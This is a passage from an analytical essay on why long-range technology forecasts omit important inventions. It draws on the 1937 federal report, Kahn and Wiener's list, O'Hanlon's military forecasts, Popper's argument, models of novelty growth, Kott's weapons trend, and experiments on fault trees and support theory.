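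Kleppner says the panels missed these things because nature is too generous for anyone to keep up with. That is a fair explanation for the supernova, and for superconductors that work at unexpectedly high temperatures, which two researchers found in a class of materials that hardly anyone else was studying. It is less convincing for quantum computation, which physicists had proposed in print in the early 1980s, or for chaos theory, which Kleppner traces back to the start of the century. The panels also missed things that were only one to five years away, so a long horizon cannot be the whole reason for omissions.

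### Kahn and Wiener's list

In most fields, Kahn and Wiener's 1967 table of 100 innovations listed far more technologies than arrived. They expected personal flying platforms, undersea colonies, human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities at night. They did much better in electronics, correctly forecasting facsimile machines, instant electronic banking and personal pagers.

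In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay writes that the forecasters still missed the most important development. He says they did not anticipate miniaturisation, or that processing would become cheap enough for people to own a computer instead of a terminal connected to a huge central computer.

Kay's statement is wrong about the list in the book. One entry is for home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. The entry from which Kay takes the pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", also covers other personal electronic equipment for communication, computing and data processing. Another is for very small battery-operated televisions costing less than $20. Kay was reading the version that Kahn and Wiener published in the journal *Daedalus*, whose wording may differ.

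His complaint is stronger if it is about emphasis. The table also lists shared computers that homes and businesses would use and pay for by the hour or the job, which is Kay's central machine with its terminals. Kahn and Wiener listed both arrangements without indicating which would matter more. Home computers got one line out of a hundred, the same as artificial moons. By the strict definition, they omitted neither miniaturisation nor the personal computer, but a reader could easily have finished the table without realising that either would be important.

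Kay also concludes that electronics was the only field in which a forecaster of the time would have underestimated the pace of change. He bases this on which items on the list failed to arrive, but that method can't identify what the list left out. To find those omissions, he would have needed a separate list of what had changed by the 1990s in fields such as medicine or freight handling.

A list of the technologies that Kahn and Wiener left out depends on which of their pages count as the forecast. Muehlhauser notes that they followed their main table with 25 less likely innovations, and then with ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. If one of those ten had arrived by 2000, they would have been wrong about it, but they would not have left it out. Kahn and Wiener also called their main projections "surprise-free", meaning that they continued existing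 tendencies, and said that the most surprising outcome would be a future without surprises. Like Gordon and Helmer, they knew that their forecast was missing something but could not say what it was.

### O'Hanlon's review of his own forecast

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, is unusual because he checked his own forecast and published the result. In a book published in 2000, he divided military technology into 29 categories and estimated how fast each would change by 2020. He started from physical limits, read the engineering literature and then asked experts, including some at the national weapons laboratories, to comment. He predicted that only two categories, computer hardware and software, would see revolutionary change, meaning change fast enough to make old weapons and tactics obsolete and new ones possible.

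In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon (2020) thinks that he was right to forecast revolutionary change for computers but should have done the same for robotics, which he had rated one step lower, at "high". By the time of his review, the US Department of Defense had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles and had used them in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere in ways he calls remarkable. His original forecast included robotics but rated it slightly too low.

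His second regret is closer to an omission. His list included computers, but he had not stressed that armed forces would make themselves vulnerable by relying on computers, and he now thinks this vulnerability deserved separate treatment.

O'Hanlon's next forecast, which looks ahead to 2040, keeps the 29 categories and adds ten: offensive cyber capabilities, networks of connected devices, quantum computing, artificial intelligence and big data, battery-powered engines, satellites, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing, and devices and substances that enhance human performance. Some of these were probably omissions from the 2000 forecast, but not all, because he chose them for what they might do by 2040. Quantum computing, for example, had little effect on warfare by 2020. All ten were also known in 2000. Armies used chemical weapons in the First World War, and the first satellite dates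 from 1957.

Broad categories also make omissions hard to see. Artificial intelligence and offensive cyber tools both consist largely of software, and the 2000 book gave its computer software category the highest possible rating. One assessor could say that O'Hanlon covered both, and another that he mentioned neither. A forecaster with 29 broad headings will nearly always have one that fits a surprise, but it will have given readers little warning.

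### Do the gaps form a pattern?

Five kinds of technology come up repeatedly in these accounts: devices based on a new physical principle; small, cheap or personal versions of large machines; software and services; complements, meaning the other technologies, skills, rules or institutions that a technology needs to be useful; and everyday and domestic goods. There is some evidence that forecasts tended to miss each kind, but there are also counter-examples for each.

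Forecasters seem to have difficulty with devices that nobody has yet demonstrated, whatever physics they use. Of the eight items on Townes's list, only nuclear reactors, transistors and lasers clearly depend on physics that nobody had in 1900. Rockets depend on Newton's laws, and radar depends on the reflection of radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz demonstrated in the 1880s. Jet engines needed better metals and compressors but no new principle. Forecasters have also been quick to list devices based on new physics once somebody had made one work. The 1937 article calls the electron tube the greatest invention of the century, and Kahn and Wiener opened their table with lasers, seven years after the first one.

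The claim that forecasts leave out small and personal versions of technologies relies heavily on the computer, and Kahn and Wiener's table weakens it. In other fields, forecasters have, if anything, expected too many personal machines. Wang's *Technological predictions* reviews forecasts from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, including one from 1951 of a two-person helicopter small enough to land on a lawn. Forecasters could easily imagine smaller versions of known machines, but they could not tell which machines would become cheap enough for people to buy.

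The evidence that forecasts left out software and services is stronger. Wang finds that writers in the magazine up to 1970 did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or software as we know it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reaches a similar result for a very different kind of publication, in a study of the breakthroughs chosen by MIT's *Technology Review*. It argues that the editors thought new technology came out of science, and so favoured what appears in scientific journals over smartphones, apps and internet content. Many of the chosen breakthroughs sound like research disciplines rather than products. Four of O'Hanlon's ten additions are also in computing and communications.

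Even here there are many counter-examples. *Popular Mechanics* predicted video calls in 1940, remote medical diagnosis in 1957 and driving without maps in 1967. In 1938 it described newspapers arriving by radio at a machine in the home. The two-way pocket phones and shared computers on Kahn and Wiener's list cover part of what Wang thinks people missed. So forecasters often named the service but attached it to the wrong equipment. They rarely listed software as a product in its own right, which people would make, sell and keep changing after the hardware was in place. This omission is narrower than the one usually alleged, and the evidence for it comes from a few collections that nobody compiled to measure what share of later technologies forecasters had predicted.

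The physicist Jim Kakalios suggests a different pattern in an interview with Big Think. He says that science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s expected a revolution in energy, with jet packs and flying cars, but the world got one in information instead. This fits the technologies Kahn and Wiener wrongly predicted fairly well, but it fits the 1937 omissions poorly, since Townes's list of them includes nuclear energy, jets and rockets.

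It is harder to test whether forecasts leave out complements, because people who compile lists of missed inventions tend to name the main device. The best evidence comes from O'Hanlon, who found that the new capabilities scientists will produce are partly foreseeable over twenty years, but that it is much harder to predict how armed forces will organise themselves around them. Drones became important partly because American forces developed new tactics for them, and computers became a liability because the same forces did not secure them. Similarly, doctors could not use penicillin widely until there were methods to purify and mass-produce it.

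Ogburn's committee is the main counter-example, because it thought at length about what surrounds an invention. It asked whether the cotton picker would send displaced workers from the South to northern cities, and it discussed how long compensation for injured workers lagged behind the arrival of fast machinery. The compensation schemes are a complement in the full sense. A forecaster can also name a complement that turns out to be unnecessary. General Motors' 1965 plan for automated driving included a control cable under the road, but today's driverless cars use their own sensors instead.

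Some forecasts included everyday and domestic goods, and others left them out. The 1937 list had television, air conditioning, prefabricated houses and trailers. In 1947 *Popular Mechanics* correctly predicted frozen meals, but it also predicted many foods made from sawdust and petroleum, which nobody wanted. *Technology Review* seems to have neglected consumer products. What a forecast included depended on who wrote it and for whom, so a magazine for hobbyists will list many household goods and a panel of atomic physicists won't list any.

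### How much of this is hindsight?

Some of the apparent pattern comes from how people collect omissions. Townes was listing misses, so the committee's recall on his eight items is zero by construction. Adding the seven successes from the newspaper's list of thirteen gives 15 important technologies, of which the committee identified seven, a recall of 0.47. That figure is no more trustworthy than zero, since the second list is as arbitrary as the first, but it gives a very different impression of the same report.

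The compiler's field also affects which omissions get listed. Townes was a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs, studied at Caltech alongside the rocket builders and helped to invent the laser, and his list leans towards physics and electronics. The polio vaccine (1955), the container ship (1956) and the contraceptive pill (1960) also arrived within 25 years of the report, but he mentions none of them. A physician or a shipowner would have listed different technologies and perhaps seen a different pattern.

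Six of the eight technologies on Townes's list (radar, jet engines, rockets, penicillin, computers and nuclear energy) also advanced very quickly because governments at war paid for them. Radar went from the detection of a single aircraft in 1935 to the air defence of Britain in 1940, while the committee's average implied that such progress would take decades. The committee may have failed to allow for the war and its budgets as much as for any particular invention.

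Forecasters who miss one technology also tend to miss those that depend on it. Townes counts both rockets and the satellites they made possible among the omissions. A forecaster who misses the computer will also miss software, video games and the internet. Software may look like a special blind spot partly because it includes so many separate things that all depend on the computer.

Hindsight also makes the early dates in the table look more significant than they were. Lilienfeld's transistor patent stands out now because transistors succeeded. In 1937 it was one of a great many patents for devices that nobody had made to work, and most of the others never produced a useful technology. Fleming's mould was likewise one of many promising laboratory results. To be sure of including the ones that later succeeded, the committee would have had to list thousands of candidates, almost all of them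 false positives.

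## Can an invention be foreseen before it is conceived?

A forecaster in 1937 could have found the transistor among thousands of unproven patents, but nobody had yet conceived of the laser. Some philosophers argue that forecasters, no matter how well informed, can never name an invention before anyone has conceived of it. If they are right, some omissions from long-range forecasts are unavoidable.

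### The argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns that reveal its future course, as Marx had claimed. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in Popper's own five steps:

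1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 1, given the effect of antibiotics alone. Step 2 matters most. Popper's short defence of step 2 is that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He also offered a formal proof, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's wider view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, disorderly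 and hard to predict over long periods. That view is weaker support, because disorder only makes prediction difficult, whereas stating tomorrow's discovery today would be a contradiction.

Step 3 claims more than the first two steps justify. McDonough illustrates this step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not know what people would later learn about farming. But somebody in Malthus's time might have predicted that harvests would keep up with the population, even without knowing how they would. Popper himself adds that his argument doesn't rule out every social prediction. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Steps 4 and 5 concern theories of history, so a technology forecaster mainly has to worry about step 2.

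Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, applied the idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists "radical conceptual innovation" among the four sources of unpredictability he found in human affairs. In his example, somebody in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel, and a listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the predictor has to describe a rim, a hub and perhaps an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

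MacIntyre's argument applies only until somebody has the idea, and a working device may come much later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about a century before anyone built one, and a forecaster could have named it at any point in that time. The argument therefore excuses only two of the eight omissions on Townes's list at most. One is the laser, and the other is perhaps nuclear energy, since nobody had yet discovered fission.

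Popper and MacIntyre also don't show that many ideas remain unconceived, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford offers historical evidence for this in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He finds that scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of while failing to think of an alternative that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists adopted. His main cases are the nineteenth-century heredity theories of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too.

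Because Stanford generalises from past cases, his conclusion depends on how much today's scientists resemble earlier ones. There are far more of them now, so they may overlook less. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants may have made science more conservative. His argument also concerns fundamental theories, and a new theory doesn't always lead to an important device. A forecaster can conclude from his argument that any list of possible technologies is probably incomplete, but can't use it to estimate how much is missing.

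### Clarke's and Kelly's lists

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke, one of the three writers whose predictions Karnofsky had scored, distinguished failures of nerve from failures of imagination. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints much of the chapter on imagination. In a failure of nerve, critics have the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that human flight was impossible, even though others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know what the stars are made of. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope, which separates light into its colours.

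Clarke considered failures of imagination less blameworthy, since nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. But Comte could have avoided his mistake without imagining it, by not saying "never". Newcomb, Comte and Rutherford (Clarke's other famous example) all denied that something could be done, so by the strict definition their forecasts were wrong but omitted nothing. X-rays are a much better example of an omission because, according to Clarke, even the most daring prophets before 1895 had never suggested that anyone would be able to look inside the human body.

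Clarke also listed expected and unexpected inventions and discoveries. The expected ones include cars, flying machines, submarines, telephones and robots. The unexpected ones include X-rays, nuclear energy, television, photography and sound recording. Some of the expected things, such as teleportation and immortality, still haven't arrived, so "expected" means only that people had imagined them. Clarke's test was whether great thinkers of the past would have understood the device. He thought Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would have understood how a helicopter or a diesel engine works but been baffled by a television, a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set.

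Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, added inventions from the following 45 years in *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He counts genetically modified crops as expected, because they are another form of breeding, and DNA fingerprinting as unexpected, because the ideas behind it would take a lot of explaining. He suggests that people expect an invention if they can picture it or compare it to something familiar. He therefore predicts that the most unexpected future inventions will depend on invisible forces, as radar and quantum computers do.

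Neither list rests on data. Kelly calls his own choices subjective and points out that Clarke did not search old publications for the first mention of each invention. Their test is also the wrong one for a forecaster, because a device that would puzzle Archimedes need not puzzle an engineer twenty years before it arrives. The test fails on four technologies. The 1937 report named television and the photoelectric cell, which Archimedes could not have understood, but according to Townes, it left out rockets and jet engines, which Archimedes might have followed quite easily.

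Kelly counts the World Wide Web as an expected invention because people had long wanted a universal library that could answer questions. However, the magazine writers Wang studied had not foreseen the network behind it.

### Describing what an unknown device will do

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments rule out stating the content of an idea that nobody has had, but not describing what it would do. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without describing a wheel, that people would one day find a way to move heavy loads with far less effort.

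Clarke quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote that people could make large ships that needed only one man to guide them, chariots that moved without animals, flying machines, and machines for walking on the sea floor. All of these now exist. Bacon foresaw what these machines would do but not how they would work. He knew nothing about engines, and his flying machine beat the air with wings like a bird's. He also gave no dates, so a reader in 1300 could not have known that motor vehicles were almost six centuries away.

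Describing an invention by its function avoids the logical problem, but forecasters can only describe functions they have thought of, and they may miss the right one. This is why X-rays are such a difficult case. Physicians before 1895 could have wished for a way to see a broken bone through the skin, but if Clarke is right, nobody had predicted one.

### Counting inventions without naming them

A forecaster can also predict how many new things will appear without saying what they will be. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of this kind in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), in which new ideas come from combining old ones in pairs. If there are *n* ideas, then

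number of possible pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs. The 101st idea can pair with each of the other 100, which brings the total to 5,050.

Suppose one pair of ideas in a hundred produces a useful new idea, and in each round inventors test every pair they have not yet tried. Starting with 100 ideas, they get about 50 new ones in the first round, 62 in the second, 112 in the third and 300 in the fourth. A forecaster can calculate these totals without knowing what any of the ideas are, but would have no realistic hope of naming the new ideas in advance, even knowing all the ingredients. Listing all 4,950 original pairs would capture every success of the first round, along with about 4,900 false positives.

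The explosive growth depends on inventors having the time and money to test every pair. Weitzman argued that they would eventually run short of both, because the pairs multiply faster than the resources for developing them. If the inventors in this example can test only 1,000 pairs per round, they get about 10 new ideas each time, however many pairs remain untested. So a forecaster needs to know the success rate and the number of tests, which are both hard to measure for real inventions.

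Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, model something slightly different, the way one new thing makes others possible. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's notion of the "adjacent possible", meaning everything that is one step away from what already exists. Their model is an urn of coloured balls. The balls in the urn stand for what could happen, and the sequence of colours drawn stands for what does happen. At the start, the urn contains *N*₀ balls, all of different colours. Each turn then follows the same rule:

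1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add *ν* + 1 balls, each of a colour that is new to the urn.

Take *N*₀ = 10, *ρ* = 8 and *ν* = 5, and suppose the first ball is red. It goes back with eight more red balls and six balls of new colours. The urn now holds 24 balls, 15 of them in colours not yet drawn, so the chance of drawing a new colour next is 15 in 24, or about 63%. If the next ball is red again, another eight red balls go in, and the chance falls to 15 in 32, or about 47%.

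*Taylor's law in innovation processes* (2020), a later paper on the model, distinguishes two meanings of "new". A colour can be newly added to the urn, or it can be drawn for the first time. The first draw may come long after the colour is added, much as the first working transistor came long after Lilienfeld's transistor patent.

Let *D* be the number of distinct colours drawn after *t* draws. Whenever a new colour comes up, one ball leaves the undrawn group and *ν* + 1 balls join it, so the group grows by *ν*. The rate at which *D* increases is the chance that the next colour is new:

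d*D*/d*t* = (*N*₀ + *νD*) ÷ (*N*₀ + (*ν* + 1)*D* + *ρt*)

After many draws, the size of *N*₀ hardly matters, and the growth of *D* depends on how *ν* compares with *ρ*.

| Condition | *D* grows in proportion to | Effect of ten times as many draws |
|---|---|---|
| *ν* < *ρ* | *t*^(*ν*/*ρ*) | About 4.2 times as many colours if *ν* = 5 and *ρ* = 8 |
| *ν* = *ρ* | *t* ÷ log *t* | Somewhat less than ten times as many |
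| *ν* > *ρ* | *t* | Ten times as many |

If *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, new colours never stop appearing, but they become rarer. Tria and colleagues found this pattern in books, an online music service, Wikipedia and a bookmarking site. The exponents ranged from 0.45 for words in books to 0.78 for tags on bookmarks. Related novelties also came closer together than in shuffled versions of the same data, as one would expect if one novelty leads to another.

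None of these data concern inventions. The researchers counted a song as new when a listener first played it and a Wikipedia page as new when a contributor first edited it, so many of the novelties already existed. Someone exploring an existing music catalogue may not behave much like an industry developing products that don't exist yet.

Even if inventions followed the same law, a forecaster would still have to convert draws into years, which means predicting how many attempts people will make. The form of the law also depends on the rule for adding colours. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with Hoppe's earlier urn, in which one novelty does not help bring about another. The number of colours in that urn grows only logarithmically, so ten times as many draws add a fixed number of new colours instead of multiplying the total. The formulas in the table hold only after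 many draws, and *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) had to look for an expression that also works in the early stages.

These models show that the rate of new inventions can be forecast without contradiction. With a good forecast of that rate, readers would know roughly how many inventions to expect beyond those listed, but not what to prepare for.

### Kott's curve of weapons

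Alexander Kott, who with Perconti scored the military forecasts for 2020, also studied a trend that continued through many inventions nobody could have named when it began. *Toward universal laws of technology evolution* (Kott, 2020) examines mobile weapons that fire directly at a target, from 1300 to 2015, including foot soldiers with bows, horse artillery, anti-tank guns and tanks. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019), his measure is a weighted sum of the logarithms of mass, speed, effective range, crew size, rate of fire and projectile energy. On this measure, weapons as different as a bowman and a tank fall close to a single curve.

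The main component is the kinetic energy that a weapon system can direct at its target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, says that this quantity doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards.

Kott argues that disruptive inventions keep the curve going. Each type of weapon improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and another type takes over. Smoothbore firearms began to overtake bows in the mid-1300s and levelled off between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s. Rifles had appeared by the mid-1500s but improved rapidly only in the mid-1800s. Someone who extended the curve in 1400 would have relied on rifles and tanks without conceiving of either.

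The change of slope limits how far ahead such a person could have seen. At the old rate, the energy measure would have grown by a factor of 1.4 between 1830 and 1860. At the new rate it grew by a factor of 4, so the forecast for 1860 would have been too low by a factor of almost three. By 2015 it would have been too low by a factor of about 600. Kott attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the political revolutions of the period. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper writes that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. The rate of progress in weapons changed after five steady centuries, and the rate can change in much newer trends too, including indices of AI capability.

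Some of the regularity may also come from how Kott built the measure. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) describes a similar method for infantry small arms since 1200. The researchers found that the energy of the arrow or bullet followed no regular trend by itself, so they combined muzzle velocity, effective range, projectile mass and rate of fire, using the weights that made the combination best fit a growth curve. Across the five types of curve they tried, the weight on rate of fire ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. They rejected the ordinary exponential because it gave rate of fire almost no importance. A smooth trend is less impressive when researchers have adjusted the measure to produce one.

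Even the break around 1830 depends partly on which curve researchers choose to fit. For small arms, Kott and colleagues tried a line with a break in 1832, a date they took from the historian John Lienhard. It fitted the data slightly better than a smoothly accelerating curve, but they preferred the curve, which was simpler and did better in their forecasting tests.

Those tests are the best evidence for the method. Kott and colleagues fitted the curves using only weapons known by 1800, then only those known by 1900, and compared the predictions with later weapons. The smooth curve's average error was about 11%. They probably calculated this on logarithms, in which case the prediction for a modern rifle would typically be off by a factor of four or five in the measure itself. This is a real test of the trend, since the later weapons played no part in the fitting. But a forecaster in 1800 would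 have faced a harder one, because the researchers knew two more centuries of history when they chose the four attributes and the types of curve.

In their forecast for 2050, they expected the logarithm of the small-arms measure to rise by 0.80, then asked whether known research could account for that rise. Faster bullets, computer-assisted aiming and heavier bullets would together add 0.78. This close match depends on assuming that better aiming increases effective range by 70%. They considered anything from 50% to 100% plausible, which would give a total between 0.65 and 0.95. The check also covers only known research, whereas the trend continued over eight centuries partly because of inventions nobody had conceived of beforehand.

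Kott infers from his curve of direct-fire weapons that soldiers in 2050 might wear powered exoskeletons and carry machine guns that are now usually mounted on vehicles. Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) reports his warning that new materials or directed-energy weapons could change the trend, and that an entirely different technology might deliver comparable energy. The forecast of exoskeletons is therefore much less certain than the forecast of weapon energy.

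A trend of this kind can help a forecaster predict how well future devices will perform a function that people already measure, but not what new functions devices will have. A forecaster who extended the weapons curve accurately from 1900 to 1945 would have had a fair idea of how much energy a tank's gun could deliver, but would still have missed radar, which detects targets rather than firing at them.

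## Why do forecasters leave out things they could have named?

Four of the technologies that Townes found missing from the 1937 report (radar, rockets, penicillin and the jet engine) already existed in some form, so they weren't left out because nobody had conceived of them. Researchers have offered several other explanations, some much better supported than others. Psychologists have shown by experiment that people underestimate how much is missing from a list. The claim that experts think about existing devices when they should think about functions rests mainly on one foresight exercise for medical devices. The idea that forecasters cling to outdated assumptions comes from historical case studies. The claim that institutions narrow the list before anyone starts forecasting is supported mostly by argument, with a few documented examples.

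### Overlooking what a list lacks

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, and the branches below it group the possible causes. The last branch is usually a catch-all for "all other problems". Like a technology forecast, a fault tree can leave out something important without looking incomplete.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree was for the event "a car fails to start", and the full version had seven major branches:

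- insufficient battery charge
- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

One group of experienced mechanics saw this tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each major branch. Another group saw a version without three of the major branches. Cars would still fail to start for the missing reasons, so this group should have put all those cases in the catch-all.

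Mechanics who saw the tree with three branches missing should have moved those branches' cases to the catch-all. But according to Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA analysts, their catch-all grew by only half as much as it should have. Suppose the mechanics who saw the full tree gave the three branches 30 cases and the catch-all 10. The second group should then have given the catch-all 40, but with half the increase they would give it 25. They would assign the other 15 cases to the remaining branches, which would look more important than they did on the full tree. People who were not mechanics neglected the missing branches much more.

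Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference, but that people thought a branch more important when it was split into two. If readers of forecasts react the same way, a list with twenty entries on computers and one on medicine will make computing seem more important, regardless of what the entries contain.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about forecasting. It compared the groups' estimates with each other, not with garage records, so it shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. The mechanics also judged a list someone else had written, whereas forecasters have to write their own. A forecaster who reads through a draft and notices no gaps will probably stop looking for more entries, but the experiment did not test that.

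### Why the catch-all stays too small

Fischhoff and colleagues attributed this to availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A fault tree with no ignition branch does little to remind people of ignition faults.

The psychologists Hirt and Castellan disputed this in 1988. They suggested that people might remember a missing cause but assign it to one of the remaining branches, because the boundaries between branches are ambiguous. With the starting-system branch gone, a mechanic might reasonably count a bad cable between the battery and the starter motor as a battery problem. The catch-all would then stay small even though the mechanic had forgotten nothing. People might also assume that whoever drew the tree had included all the important causes.

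Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They gave participants cover stories of varying credibility, and separately observed which causes people could produce and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity made it worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove the ambiguity from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like. So Hirt and Castellan seem to have identified a real part of the effect without replacing the original explanation.

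Forecasts with broad headings have the same ambiguity. An author who thought of offensive cyber tools could file them under a heading as broad as O'Hanlon's "computer software" and consider the list complete.

Expertise helps somewhat. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew the subject well were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Technology forecasters probably benefit less from expertise than mechanics do, because a mechanic sees many cars that won't start and usually finds out why, while a forecaster might live to see the outcome of only two or three twenty-year forecasts.

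### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general explanation, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the rule for choosing between two possibilities, A and B, when exactly one of them must be true:

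judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

People usually give a catch-all category less support than the combined support they would give the possibilities it covers if they considered each one separately.

Suppose that exactly one of three technologies will power most new lorries in 2050. A forecaster who considers them separately gives batteries a support of 10, hydrogen 5 and overhead wires 5. The probability for batteries is then 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Now suppose the question lists only batteries and "something else", and that grouping hydrogen and overhead wires this way halves their combined support from 10 to 5. The probability for batteries rises to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, and the probability for "something else" falls from 50% to 33%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each technology.

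| Technology | Support | Probability when all three are listed | Probability against "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 25% | 40% |
| Overhead wires | 5 | 25% | 40% |
| Total | 20 | 100% | 147% |

The last column adds up to 147%, but the total can't exceed 100% if only one technology can win. Brenner and Koehler cite many studies in which real judgments by both experts and non-experts also added up to more than 100%. The excess appears when the alternatives are grouped into a catch-all. When people compare two named possibilities, the two probabilities usually add up to about 100%, so people are not simply favouring whatever the question names.

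It also grows when the named possibilities look stronger. In a 1997 study by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, participants read about a murder with five suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. The five probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the evidence against every suspect was stronger. Brenner and Koehler suggest a reason, using an election as an example. When people judge a popular incumbent's chances, they may look for reasons he could lose without considering who could beat him. When they judge a weak challenger's chances, they are more likely to think about each rival. Similarly, a forecaster who is confident about batteries may ask what could go wrong with them without asking what could replace them. If so, careful research on the leading possibilities could lead forecasters to give even less probability to everything else.

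The discount varies, so the halving in the lorry example is only an illustration. In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler found that it depended on the possibility and the catch-all that contained it. Tversky and Koehler found that people's totals were more excessive when they gave probabilities than frequencies. The mechanics in the car experiment were counting cases out of 100, so the discount may be larger in forecasts stated as probabilities than that experiment suggests.

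Spelling out what a catch-all contains does not always make people think it more likely. Edward Wisniewski and colleagues compared short descriptions of events with longer ones that named examples, and found no sign of the increase in probability that support theory predicts. When the examples were untypical, people gave the longer descriptions lower probabilities. If people are asked about "other ways of powering lorries, such as sails", they may think mainly of sails and give a very low probability. A forecaster who fills out the catch-all with far-fetched examples could therefore make readers take it less seriously.

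These experiments explain why people give too little probability to possibilities missing from a list. They provide less direct evidence about why the person making the list leaves those possibilities out.

### Thinking in devices

One explanation is that experts who start from an existing device, rather than its function, have no reason to list other ways of doing the same job. An expert asked how syringes will improve may think of finer needles and safer caps. If the same expert is asked how drugs could be delivered into the body, the list may also include skin patches, inhalers and needle-free jets, all of which would compete with the syringe.

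In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi, dell'Orletta and colleagues (2019) examined the outcomes five years after a foresight exercise on the medical device industry. (Foresight is usually broader than forecasting and is meant to help people prepare for several possible futures.) They found both false positives and false negatives, which they attribute to cognitive and motivational biases. They trace these biases to the experts' inability to reason systematically about functions throughout the exercise.

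This evidence is unusually relevant because the main studies of forecasting accuracy did not look for false negatives. The experts also missed developments that were only five years away, as Kleppner's physicists did.

The evidence for why experts miss technologies is weaker than the evidence that they miss them. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that experts missed a technology, but not that they would have found it by thinking about functions. To test that, researchers would have to give two similar panels the same task, teach only one to reason about functions, and compare both lists with what later arrived. The researchers who made this diagnosis also propose a method for reducing these biases, so they had some reason to favour an explanation that their method could address.

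Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, reviewed the wider literature on cognitive biases. They note that foresight researchers have paid less attention to experts' biases than forecasting researchers have. Their review makes it more plausible that such biases affect foresight exercises, but it doesn't test the medical-device result again.

Older forecasts provide some evidence against this explanation. Roger Bacon and *Popular Mechanics* often named the right function but attached it to the wrong equipment, so at least some people can think about functions. The problem may be more common among specialists, who know the existing devices well and may have spent their careers improving them. Marconi, who saw radio as a substitute for the telegraph wire, fits that description. Thinking about functions also can't help when nobody has thought of the relevant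 one, as may have happened with X-rays.

### Outdated assumptions

Forecasters can also miss a technology because they believe something that is no longer true. The political scientist William Ascher called this assumption drag in *Forecasting* (1978), a study of past American forecasts in fields that included population, energy, transport and technology. He found that a forecast's accuracy usually depended more on its core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method, and that forecasters often kept those assumptions after the evidence had contradicted them. For example, American population forecasters went on assuming low birth rates after the post-war baby boom had begun.

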